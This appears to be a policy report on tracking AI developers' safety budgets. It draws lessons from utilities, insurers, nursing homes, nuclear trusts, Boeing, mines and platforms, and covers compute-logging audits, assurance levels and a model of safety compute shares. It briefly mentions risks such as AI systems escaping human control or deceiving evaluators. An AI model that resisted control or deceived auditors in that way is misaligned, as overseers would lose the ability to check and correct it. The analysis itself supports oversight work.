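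Ordinary shareholders cannot force or prevent a cut to the safety budget by voting, because the seven founders hold a majority of ordinary votes, which also lets them elect the remaining directors. This protects the budget from impatient investors but leaves it dependent on the judgment of the founders and trustees. As a "controlled company", Anthropic can also skip some of the stock exchange's rules on independent directors.

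### Should the law require a published safety budget?

A law could require a developer that had just cut its safety team to report in the same way as one with good news. It would also make lies easier to punish, because an investor or attorney general could challenge the factual accuracy of a defined figure such as "6% of research compute", but not of a vague phrase such as "significant resources".

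Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. They already need to know which jobs run on which chips, so most of the extra expense would come from classifying mixed projects and paying someone to check the results. If that cost $10 million a year, it would be 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A rule could spare smaller developers by setting a higher revenue threshold than the state laws use.

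Trade secrecy is a better reason to keep the underlying records confidential than to hide the percentage. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. If a budget rule had the same exception, developers might redact the percentage, so lawmakers would have to specify that the exception doesn't cover it.

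Box-ticking is the most serious problem. Once newspapers rank companies by safety share, managers have a reason to relabel product work or run wasteful experiments, much as BP worked on reducing minor injuries while the danger of an explosion grew. Requiring disclosure without setting a minimum share would reduce that pressure but not remove it. The test in Europe's code is whether resources suit the risk, which is better than a single target. But applying that test takes expert officials with enough time, and the public has to trust their judgment without seeing the evidence.

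Requiring the largest developers to disclose a few narrowly defined financial figures, and to open the records to a regulator, would probably be worth the trouble. A legal minimum for safety spending would be premature while experts still disagree about what counts as safety work. New York might be able to try disclosure without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. Developers could challenge such a rule in court by arguing that the legislature never mentioned budgets.

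## How have other industries made safety money traceable?

Gas companies, health insurers and the owners of nuclear power plants already have to account for money meant for safety or care, as AI developers would if a law made them publish their safety budgets. The existing requirements have exposed shortfalls, but companies have also found ways to meet them without doing much more for safety.

### Approved budgets for gas pipelines

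On September 9, 2010, a gas transmission pipe belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The blast killed eight people, injured dozens and destroyed 38 homes, according to KPBS (2013).

PG&E is a regulated monopoly. Every few years it tells the California Public Utilities Commission what it expects to spend, and the commission sets customers' rates to cover the costs it approves. Approval doesn't usually oblige PG&E to spend the money as planned, because managers may need to move it when a storm hits or a pipe fails early.

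After the explosion, Overland Consulting, working for the commission, compared PG&E's approved budgets with its actual spending. It found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes. In 2013 Overland reported another $50 million that PG&E had not spent on the smaller lines that serve neighborhoods. Claims Journal (2013) notes that the auditors couldn't say exactly where that money had gone. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than it received from customers.

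Even with approved budgets to compare against, experts disagreed about whether PG&E had underspent on safety. In the penalty case, PG&E's opponents argued that it had underspent by $156 million between 1997 and 2010, while its own expert used a different method and concluded that it had overspent. In 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, including $850 million that shareholders had to pay for gas safety improvements.

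California now requires its big utilities to file a risk spending accountability report each year, which compares spending on each safety, reliability or maintenance program with the amount the commission approved. Where possible, the reports also count units of work, such as repairs completed. A utility must explain any large gap, such as an operating program that is more than $10 million over or under budget.

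The California Public Utilities Commission's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) shows how a spending total can obscure a shortfall in one area. PG&E spent 15.4% more than its approved budget overall, mostly because of its electricity business, but $159 million (27.3%) less than approved on operating and maintaining gas transmission and storage.

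One program replaces worn overhead wires outside the areas with the highest fire risk. The commission had approved $46.9 million for 2024, and PG&E spent $4.9 million. PG&E first said it had moved the money to wildfire protection, then said the money had mainly gone to emergency repairs, extra capacity and new poles. Commission staff asked how much went to each, but PG&E didn't tell them. The staff wrote that it was therefore "impossible to verify" whether the decision was prudent, and recommended that PG&E report the amounts.

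The commission's consumer advocates argued that skipping planned replacements had left worn wires to fail. They calculated that PG&E had underspent on the program by $101 million over five years and had overspent its budget for emergency replacements by about $220 million in 2024.

Other gaps between approved and actual spending turned out to mean much less. PG&E appeared to spend 79% less than approved on emergency preparedness, but it had moved much of that work to new accounting codes. It overspent by 74% on replacing other worn overhead equipment because each job cost almost twice as much as the commission had assumed. Someone who saw only the spending figures would have thought PG&E was replacing far more equipment than planned.

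The reports are weaker than an audit. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) criticizes the commission for not regularly checking whether utilities spent approved money as authorized. Ava supplies power to customers who also pay PG&E for delivery, so it has an interest in keeping PG&E's charges down. The commission does audit some balancing accounts, and its auditors (2026) examined PG&E's for 2024. A balancing account tracks one kind of cost separately so that the utility can refund unspent money to customers or, in some cases, recover an overspend from them. Because unspent money is refunded, the utility doesn't increase its profit by cutting a program that has such an account.

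It is hard to tell whether the spending reports have made Californians safer, because the state changed many other pipeline and wildfire rules in the same years. PG&E's *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* explains that the decision that set the requirements for the spending reports also required utilities to report on safety performance. Regulators can therefore compare spending with results, even if they can't prove that the spending caused the results.

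### A minimum share for health insurers

The Affordable Care Act, a 2010 US law, set a minimum medical loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that health insurers spend on customers' care. Lawmakers worried that too much premium money was going to administration, marketing and profit. Insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims and quality improvement in plans for individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in plans for large employers, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers estimated to pay $759M in medical loss ratio rebates in 2026* (2026). Employers that pay their workers' claims themselves are exempt.

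An insurer that misses the minimum must refund the difference to its customers. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and pays $40 million in taxes and fees, which the law lets it subtract from premiums. It spends $730 million on claims and $20 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is $750 million divided by $960 million, or about 78%. Reaching 80% would take $768 million, so it owes $18 million. The real calculation uses a three-year average, so that one year of unusually low claims doesn't decide the result.

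Insurers file the figures with the federal government, which can examine their records. They had paid $14.4 billion in rebates through 2025 and expect to pay $759.2 million for 2026, the least since 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Insurers set to pay out $759M in 2026 MLR rebates* (2026). KFF's *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (2026) is the source of that estimate, which is based on insurers' preliminary figures. The amounts vary widely, with a record $2.5 billion in 2020, according to KFF's *2024 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (2024). A large rebate may mean only that an insurer expected more claims than it got, not that it skimped on care.

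Most disputes are about which costs count as quality improvement. In the example, the insurer could avoid the whole rebate by persuading regulators that $18 million of its office costs improved care. Federal examiners found insurers counting overhead such as rent and marketing as quality improvement. Other insurers paid bonuses to doctors and hospitals when the insurer's ratio would otherwise have been too low. In 2022 the government tightened the rules so that insurers could count only costs directly related to improving care and bonuses tied to measurable clinical standards.

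Insurers can also raise the ratio without relabeling anything, by paying more for the same care. Economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found that in the first years of the rule, insurers below the minimum mostly closed the gap by paying more in claims. Claims costs rose about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, while premiums didn't fall. Some of the extra money may have bought better care, but lawmakers had hoped for lower premiums. An insurer allowed to keep a fifth of its premiums for overhead and profit also has some reason to want total costs to grow.

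This rule has the clearest consequence of any compared here, because the customers who overpaid get the money. Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026) puts the average rebate for 2024 at about $192 for each of 8.6 million people. The rebates don't depend on proving that an insurer intended to miss the target.

### Nursing homes and their owners' other companies

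Several states have set similar minimums for nursing homes, where too few nurses can lead to falls, infections and deaths. After COVID-19 killed many residents, New York began requiring homes in 2022 to spend at least 70% of revenue on direct resident care, including 40% on staff who work with residents. A home that falls short must pay the difference to the state. More than 200 homes sued, arguing that the rule would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them. New Jersey's minimum is 90% and Massachusetts's is 75%, but each state counts different costs.

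Nursing homes often argue that they can't afford more staff, and the average profit margin in their federal cost reports, 0.13%, seems to support them. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, suspected that owners were taking profits out through other companies they controlled. For example, an owner might sell a home's building to a second company they control and have the home pay that company a high rent. The rent reduces the home's reported profit, but the owner still receives the money through the second company.

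Gandhi and Olenski used records from Illinois, which has required nursing homes to report payments to related companies for more than two decades. They compared each home's costs before and after it started buying from a related company. Net real estate costs rose by $1,744 per bed per year, or 42% of the average, although the home was usually in the same building. Management costs rose by $1,124 per bed, or 25%. Care and day-to-day operations changed little, so better buildings or managers probably don't explain the increases.

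Gandhi and Olenski estimated that markups charged by related companies hid 68% of the nursing home industry's profits in 2019. Homes that paid related companies hid an average of about $379,000 each. If homes had spent all the hidden profit on registered nurses, each resident would have had 0.93 hours of a nurse's time per day instead of 0.69. Gandhi and Olenski don't suggest that owners could or should give up all of this profit, and they think the practice is mostly legal.

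The figures come from one state, but KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* found that nearly three-quarters of American nursing homes do business with related companies.

A New York nursing home might reach its minimum for direct care spending by inflating staffing costs, but not by inflating rent, which doesn't count as direct care. Suppose a home with $10 million in revenue pays $7 million to a staffing agency that its owner also controls. The agency spends $6 million on nurses and keeps $1 million. The home's books show 70% of revenue going to care, but only 60% is spent on it.

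Federal rules for cost reports are meant to prevent this by generally requiring a home to report what the related company spent rather than what it charged. The advocacy group Consumer Voice argues in its *2023 Related Party Report* (2024) that the cost reports don't include enough detail about these transactions, and it finds little sign that the government examines them. AI developers that buy compute from their own shareholders raise a similar problem, but an auditor could avoid it by counting chip-hours instead of dollars.

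### Money set aside for closing nuclear plants

After a nuclear plant shuts down, its owner must remove radioactive equipment and clean the site, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The plant no longer earns anything by then, and an owner that has spent its profits or gone bankrupt can't pay. Since 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required plant owners to show that they will have the money. Most build up a trust fund during the plant's working life.

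The money sits in a trust outside the owner's control, and the owner can generally withdraw it only for decommissioning. This is a form of ring-fencing, or setting money aside for one purpose by law or contract. An ordinary company can record a future cost in its accounts without keeping any cash for it. If PG&E had kept its pipe maintenance money in a similar trust, managers couldn't have used it for something else, though the maintenance might still have been delayed if nobody scheduled it.

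A formula sets the minimum amount that U.S. nuclear plant owners must secure for decommissioning. For a large reactor, it starts at $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the design, and rises with the cost of labor, energy and waste disposal. Owners report their balances to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least every two years, and yearly when a plant is near closing. An owner whose fund is short can add cash, obtain a guarantee, or show that expected investment growth will cover the gap.

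After stock prices fell in the 2008 financial crisis, the NRC found shortfalls at about two dozen reactors and asked the owners how they would make up the difference. Markets later recovered. Nuclear trusts can at least spread their investments, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which depends on OpenAI's shares.

Ring-fencing also can't correct a bad estimate. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office compared the NRC's formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors. At five of them, the formula covered only 57% to 76% of the expected cost, so an owner could meet the minimum and still not have enough money.

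Owners have also asked to spend the money on other things. In 2015 the NRC let the owner of Vermont Yankee, a closed plant, use part of its trust to manage spent fuel, over Vermont's objections. The fuel needed managing, but the state worried that too little would be left for the cleanup. Even so, a company has to ask before spending the money on something else, and the public can see the request. There is some evidence that the approach works, since owners have finished dismantling several plants, including Maine Yankee in 2005.

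### Boeing's $455 million

Boeing's safety obligation came from a criminal case. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, as Ryan (2026) recounts in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Boeing admitted that employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about part of the plane's flight control software. In 2021 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company improved its compliance program, among other conditions. In May 2024 they decided Boeing had broken the agreement.

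Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) would have required the company to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety during three years of probation. The government would have chosen an independent monitor, who would have filed a public summary of each annual report. But a judge rejected the plea that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in overseeing the monitor.

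The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) kept the $455 million requirement but moved enforcement from the court to prosecutors, who alone decide whether Boeing has broken the agreement. If it has, they can extend the agreement for up to a year or prosecute. At least twice a year, Boeing must show them how much it has spent. Boeing also hires a compliance consultant, whose fees don't count toward the $455 million. The Seattle Times (2026) notes that the company got more say over who would oversee it than it had under earlier deals.

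The obligation was still in force in early December 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the trial court dismissed the charge in November 2025. An appeals court rejected the victims' families' challenge to the deal, and its decision took effect in June 2026. The agreement lasts two years from its signing or the consultant's hiring, whichever came later, so it will run until at least late May 2027 unless prosecutors end it early.

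The public can't easily track the money, because the agreement doesn't require Boeing to publish what it tells prosecutors. Boeing's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 give the amounts of the fine and the victims' compensation fund in the note on legal proceedings, but don't mention the $455 million (Boeing, 2026). No public evidence shows whether Boeing is on track or has fallen short.

The $455 million also requires less new spending than it appears to. Over the three years in the original proposal, it comes to about $152 million a year. Prosecutors described this as roughly 75% more than Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance program in 2024, which implies a plan of about $87 million. At that rate, Boeing would have spent about $260 million over three years anyway, so about $195 million is new money.

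Even the $195 million may be too high, because the $455 million target includes quality and safety programs, while the planned figure covers only compliance. Any aircraft maker pays for quality inspections, so if Boeing can count those it would have carried out anyway, it could reach the target without spending much more than before. The agreement doesn't say which quality and safety costs qualify, so prosecutors have to decide.

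### Safety records in mining companies' accounts

Some rules require disclosure without setting a budget or a minimum. The Massey Energy mine explosion in 2010 led Congress to add such a rule to that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act. Companies that file reports with the SEC must include the safety records of the mines they operate. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* lists serious violations, inspectors' orders, proposed penalties and deaths among the items they report.

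Federal inspectors had already been publishing the same records on a government website, so the rule changed where people would see the information but not what was available. That made the rule a good natural experiment. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't, and found that safety improved after the rule took effect.

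A conference summary by Christensen and colleagues reports that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11%. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, describes a version of the study that covered 151 owners and found 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries. Mines also produced less per worker, which suggests that companies slowed down or moved workers to safety tasks.

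Investors seem to have paid attention. An earlier version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% after the announcement of an order to clear an area because of imminent danger. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of about $20 million, which is large enough to concern its chief executive.

The comparison is imperfect because companies that file with the SEC tend to be larger and may have reacted more strongly to the Massey disaster for other reasons. Mines also report their own injuries, so a mine could improve its record by persuading workers not to report them. But citations, which inspectors write, fell by about as much as reported injuries.

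Mining provides the best evidence that disclosure alone can change behavior, but mining companies disclose violations and deaths, not spending. A company can't improve that record by reclassifying office costs as safety spending. Publishing a safety budget might have a weaker effect, since investors could read a higher number as either greater care or lower profit.

### Moderators at social media companies

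Social media companies resemble AI developers more than mines do. No regulator sets their prices, and many of their employees do some safety work alongside other tasks. European lawmakers worried that the companies had too few people checking posts, especially in smaller languages. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. Platforms publish these reports twice a year, and independent auditors check each platform's compliance with the law annually.

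In late 2023, X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 moderators for the EU, while YouTube reported almost 17,000. These figures are hard to compare because the platforms differ in size and content, and moderators who work in several languages can be counted more than once. Comparing X's successive reports was more useful to regulators. Its next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators, and they covered seven EU languages, down from 11. In May 2024, the European Commission demanded internal documents and an explanation from X.

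The law sets no minimum number of moderators, so a cut isn't a violation in itself. The commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for failing to manage the risks the law covers. Its €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges. The staffing figures gave officials a reason to ask questions, but there is no good evidence that they led X to hire more moderators.

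Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got more detailed figures by compelling X, formerly Twitter, to answer questions. Elon Musk had bought the company in October 2022 and cut its staff heavily, and eSafety was receiving more complaints about hate on Twitter than on any other platform. eSafety published X's answers in January 2024. They showed that trust and safety staff had fallen by 30% worldwide and 45% in the Asia-Pacific region, and that the number of engineers working on trust and safety had dropped from 279 to 55.

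The regulator also asked about results. X had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for direct messages. The slowdown could have had other causes, but it makes it harder to argue that the cuts removed only waste.

Legally requiring companies to answer questions has drawbacks too. The regulator depends largely on the company's own answers, and the public sees the results months after the cuts. In a separate inquiry about child sexual abuse material, eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer fully. X argued it didn't have to answer because the notice had gone to Twitter, which no longer existed after a merger. It lost in court in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025.

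### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| Case | What counts | Who checks | After a shortfall | Weakness | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California utilities | Spending and work done, against approved budgets | Commission staff; auditors for some accounts | Company explains; refunds from some accounts | Costs move between programs | Effect on accidents unclear |
| US health insurers | Care and quality costs as a share of premiums | Federal government | Rebate to customers | Overhead relabeled as quality; higher claims | $14.4 billion in rebates through 2025; premiums didn't fall |
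| New York nursing homes | Direct care as a share of revenue | State | Payment to state | Inflated payments to related companies | Effect on care unclear |
| US nuclear plants | Money held for decommissioning | NRC | Owner adds money or a guarantee | Low estimates; wider uses | Several plants dismantled |
| Boeing | Compliance, quality and safety spending | Prosecutors | Extension or prosecution | Broad category; no public figures | None public |
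| US mines | Violations, orders and deaths | Mine inspectors | No penalty from the disclosure rule itself | Injuries may go unreported | About 11% fewer citations and injuries |
| Large platforms in the EU | Moderators by language | Auditors and the European Commission | Questions; a fine only if the law is broken | Companies count differently | Exposed a cut at X |
| X in Australia | Safety staff before and after a takeover | eSafety | Publicity; a fine for not answering | Figures come from the company | Showed cuts and slower responses |

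The utility and nuclear rules depend on a regulator with considerable power over the company. California's commission can compare PG&E's spending with a budget because it approved that budget when it set the rates, and nobody can run a nuclear plant without a license from the NRC. AI developers set their own prices, and no American regulator approves their budgets. An official who found that Larch, the imaginary developer, had spent $200 million on safety research could compare that figure only with Larch's own promise or its spending in earlier years.

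Engineers also agree on much of what makes a pipeline dangerous, and replacing a corroded pipe is clearly safety work. Even so, PG&E's accounting codes made the spending hard to trace. With AI, experts disagree about which dangers matter most, and one project can make a model both safer and more capable. An 80% rule for health insurers works reasonably well because nearly all of the qualifying money goes to medical bills, and the disputes are mostly about quality improvement, a small part of the total. For an AI developer, the disputed category might be most of the safety budget.

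Insurers also pay hospitals and doctors, who have their own records of the payments. A developer's safety researchers are its own employees and use chips that it owns or rents. The cloud company's bill can confirm how many chips the developer rented, but not which team used them. For that, an auditor would have to rely on the developer's internal logs, which, like the nursing home's books, are kept by the company being audited.

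Results are also harder to check in AI. Mines have enough injuries and citations for economists to detect an 11% change, but the AI disasters that most worry safety researchers may happen only once or never. The mining study therefore doesn't show that publishing AI safety budgets would reduce those dangers.

In some ways, though, tracking safety work would be easier in AI. The United States has about 15,000 nursing homes but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a small team of skilled auditors could visit every developer. Chip use is also much easier to track than a pipe repair or a nurse's working day, because it leaves records.

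## How could safety budgets at AI developers be tracked?

An auditor could use chip records to work out how much computing power a developer's safety researchers had used, but not whether the company had just laid off half of those researchers. Measures of money, staff and compute each show some cuts and miss others, so a good tracking system needs more than one.

### Dollars, staff or chips?

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, reports all three measures of its safety work. The table shows how five decisions by Larch's managers would affect each measure.

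| What Larch does | Dollars | Staff | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays off half its safety researchers and has AI agents run their experiments | Fall | Falls | No change |
| Moves half the safety team's chips to training a new model | Fall only if Larch charges teams for chips | No change | Fall |
| Stops paying outside experts to test its models | Fall | No change | No change |
| Keeps the same compute budget but pays its supplier a higher price | No change | No change | Fall |
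| Gives safety researchers a raise | Rise | No change | No change |

Dollars are the only unit that covers everything from salaries to experts' fees, and financial auditors already know how to check them. But a dollar figure requires a price for chip use, and many developers may never charge their own teams for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that works this way has no cost figure for its safety team's chip use unless it decides to produce one.

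Payroll records make staff numbers easy to audit, but headcount doesn't show whether researchers can get chips. As AI agents take over more of the work, headcount is also becoming a worse guide to how much research gets done.

Compute is probably the best main measure, because machines record it automatically and a supplier can't distort it by changing prices. Compute leaves out pay and outside experts, so a developer should also report its safety staff and cash spending.

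### Logging and publishing compute use

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants developers to slow down, proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a first step toward slowing AI progress, because enforcing nearly any limit on AI research requires knowing how chips are being used. The same records could be used to check whether a company has kept a safety pledge.

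In Dean and Larsen's detailed version, a developer would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would show its owner, how many chip-hours it used, on what kind of chip and when, and the code and data it involved. It would also link to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. When a model answers a customer, the log would show the model, how much text it handled, and whether the exchange will help train future models. The company would keep a transcript unless it had agreed not to store that customer's data.

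The developer would then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, because a new chip can do several times as much work per hour as an old one. Suppose Larch's safety team used 1,000 hours on old chips while other teams used 9,000 hours on chips that are three times as fast. The safety team used 10% of the chip-hours but only 3.6% of the computing power (1,000 out of 28,000 old-chip hours).

Next, staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories, using Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities work. The company would also estimate its idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use. The table shows Dean and Larsen's made-up figures for a developer today and after a deliberate slowdown.

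| Use of compute | Today | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

"Other research" includes any research that does little to improve capabilities, which could be a study of how people use the product rather than safety research. Checking a safety pledge would therefore require a separate line for safety research, which Lifland's description of the scheme includes.

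Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish a report every two weeks. Each report would give the split, explain the method, list the conversion ratios for different chips, estimate the error rate, and describe any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research. The developer would choose these at random, with a project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

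Random sampling makes it risky to relabel product work on a large scale. If mislabeled projects use 10% of the compute in the sampled category, 30 independent draws have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they use only 2%, the chance is 45% for a single report but close to 100% over a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognize from a short description that the label was wrong.

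The report would first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want companies to move the report as soon as possible to a channel with "real liability", such as their financial disclosures. They expect directors and executives would then check the figures carefully to avoid publishing something false.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland writes that the auditor has to confirm that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using hidden ones. The scheme's two general weaknesses are therefore mislabeled work and hidden compute. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat.

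An error of 6% would matter little for a limit on capabilities research, which takes about two-thirds of compute in their example, but it might be too large for checking a safety budget. If the 6% is a share of all compute, it exceeds the 4% that goes to other research, and an auditor couldn't distinguish a company that had doubled this research from one that had ended it. If it is 6% of each category, the 4% figure would be off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which would be accurate enough for most pledges.

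Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they write that they aren't very confident in any given detail.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. This is a good objection to auditing a claim that a model would never resist human control, since there is no settled way to test that. The objection is much weaker for the share of compute spent on safety research, as long as the company defines safety research before it starts counting.

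### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who spends three weeks testing a model from outside can't say much about a company's budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
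| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of a model; company statements; some interviews | One system has no glaring problems, assuming the company is honest |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Compute allocation records; samples of logs; internal documents; interviews across departments | The company follows its policies in the areas examined and hasn't been careless or selective there |
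| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models; detailed compute accounts with cryptographic protection; authority to examine anything | Subtle errors are unlikely, and so is deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; surprise inspections | The company isn't deceiving auditors about anything important |

Checking a spending pledge requires at least AAL-2, the lowest level at which auditors typically get compute allocation records. Suppose Larch reports that 10.3% of its research compute went to safety. At AAL-1, an auditor would have to take Larch's word. At AAL-2, the auditor could sample jobs, compare their labels with the logs, and interview the people who ran them. These checks would probably reveal careless labeling, but they might not catch a company that deliberately falsified its records.

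Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investments began soon.

AAL-2 is probably good enough for a first round of budget audits. Much of the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge arose because nobody had defined the amount or published records, and an auditor could have fixed both problems without needing to detect lies. Even a failed audit can be useful, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company that can't account for its compute may not fully understand its own activities.

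### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic calls the outsiders it has promised to bring in "embedded evaluators" because they work inside the company. It named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on September 18, 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture's specialists will mainly test models and safeguards, but embedded evaluators can also check that a company keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards existed yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

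EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic by mid-October. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact sensitive information in categories it set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

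The evaluators' published work has so far been about the pace of AI progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR based one of its two November reports on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Evaluators with this much access could probably also check Anthropic's estimate of a 6% safety share.

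Other developers may soon have outside auditors too. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire them by December 31. The agreement follows the White House accord the companies signed in September. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research, so the auditors may have no budget promise to check.

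Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims by developers and report the results publicly. Apollo, which tests models for deception, warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

Independence is a problem even for evaluators with excellent access. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. By December 15, it aims to publish a proposal on how governments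 could support evaluators.

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers let it use their models for free. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 in model credits that METR used to investigate a hack at Hugging Face. Free credits are a smaller conflict of interest than a consulting contract, but an evaluator that depends on them still needs the developer's goodwill. California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

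### Should safety get a fixed share?

Even a pledge that auditors can check might allocate compute badly. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a developer should divide its compute while AI is improving very quickly. The model runs from the arrival of AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capabilities research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if the developer keeps these shares. He took this number from an AI Futures Project scenario and also ran the model with 25%.

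Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. If *s* is safety's share of compute in percent, knowledge grows each month by:

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s*/5))

In the model, half of the safety learning at a 5% share of compute would happen even without dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns, so raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The model multiplies the risk at any moment by e^(−*S*), where *S* is the safety knowledge so far. After a year at 5%, *S* is about 1.03, and the risk is 36% of what it would be with no safety knowledge. After a year at 14.8%, the risk is 25% of that level.

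The 14.8% is the largest constant share of compute that safety could receive if customers gave up no more than 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months. That share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A plan in which customers lose the same value but safety gets more compute at the beginning lowers it to 51.0%. This plan gives safety over a third of all compute at first, then gradually reduces the share to 5% by the halfway point in capabilities. Early research helps more because it reduces all the risk that comes later. Customers also lose less from it, since there is less compute to give up and the models are not yet as useful.

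In this example, a fixed share achieves about 72% of the risk reduction from the front-loaded plan. It is a reasonable second best, and a company can do better by treating the share as a minimum and spending more than that early.

Gan also examines what happens if a regulator has to set fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the ten of the model's 13 possibilities where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, committing early leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what the regulator could achieve by choosing fixed shares with full knowledge. When safety research does improve capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points if customers can immediately use all the compute that research no longer needs. Such research speeds up AI progress, so an informed regulator could give safety a larger share.

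Gan's percentages shouldn't go directly into a pledge, because they depend on assumed levels of danger that nobody can measure. The model includes only one developer, represents that developer's rivals as a deadline, and takes the growth of compute as given. It also assumes that a regulator can see and control how the developer uses its chips, which no regulator can do today. The case for starting early is more general, but it weakens if what researchers learn from today's models doesn't apply to later ones.

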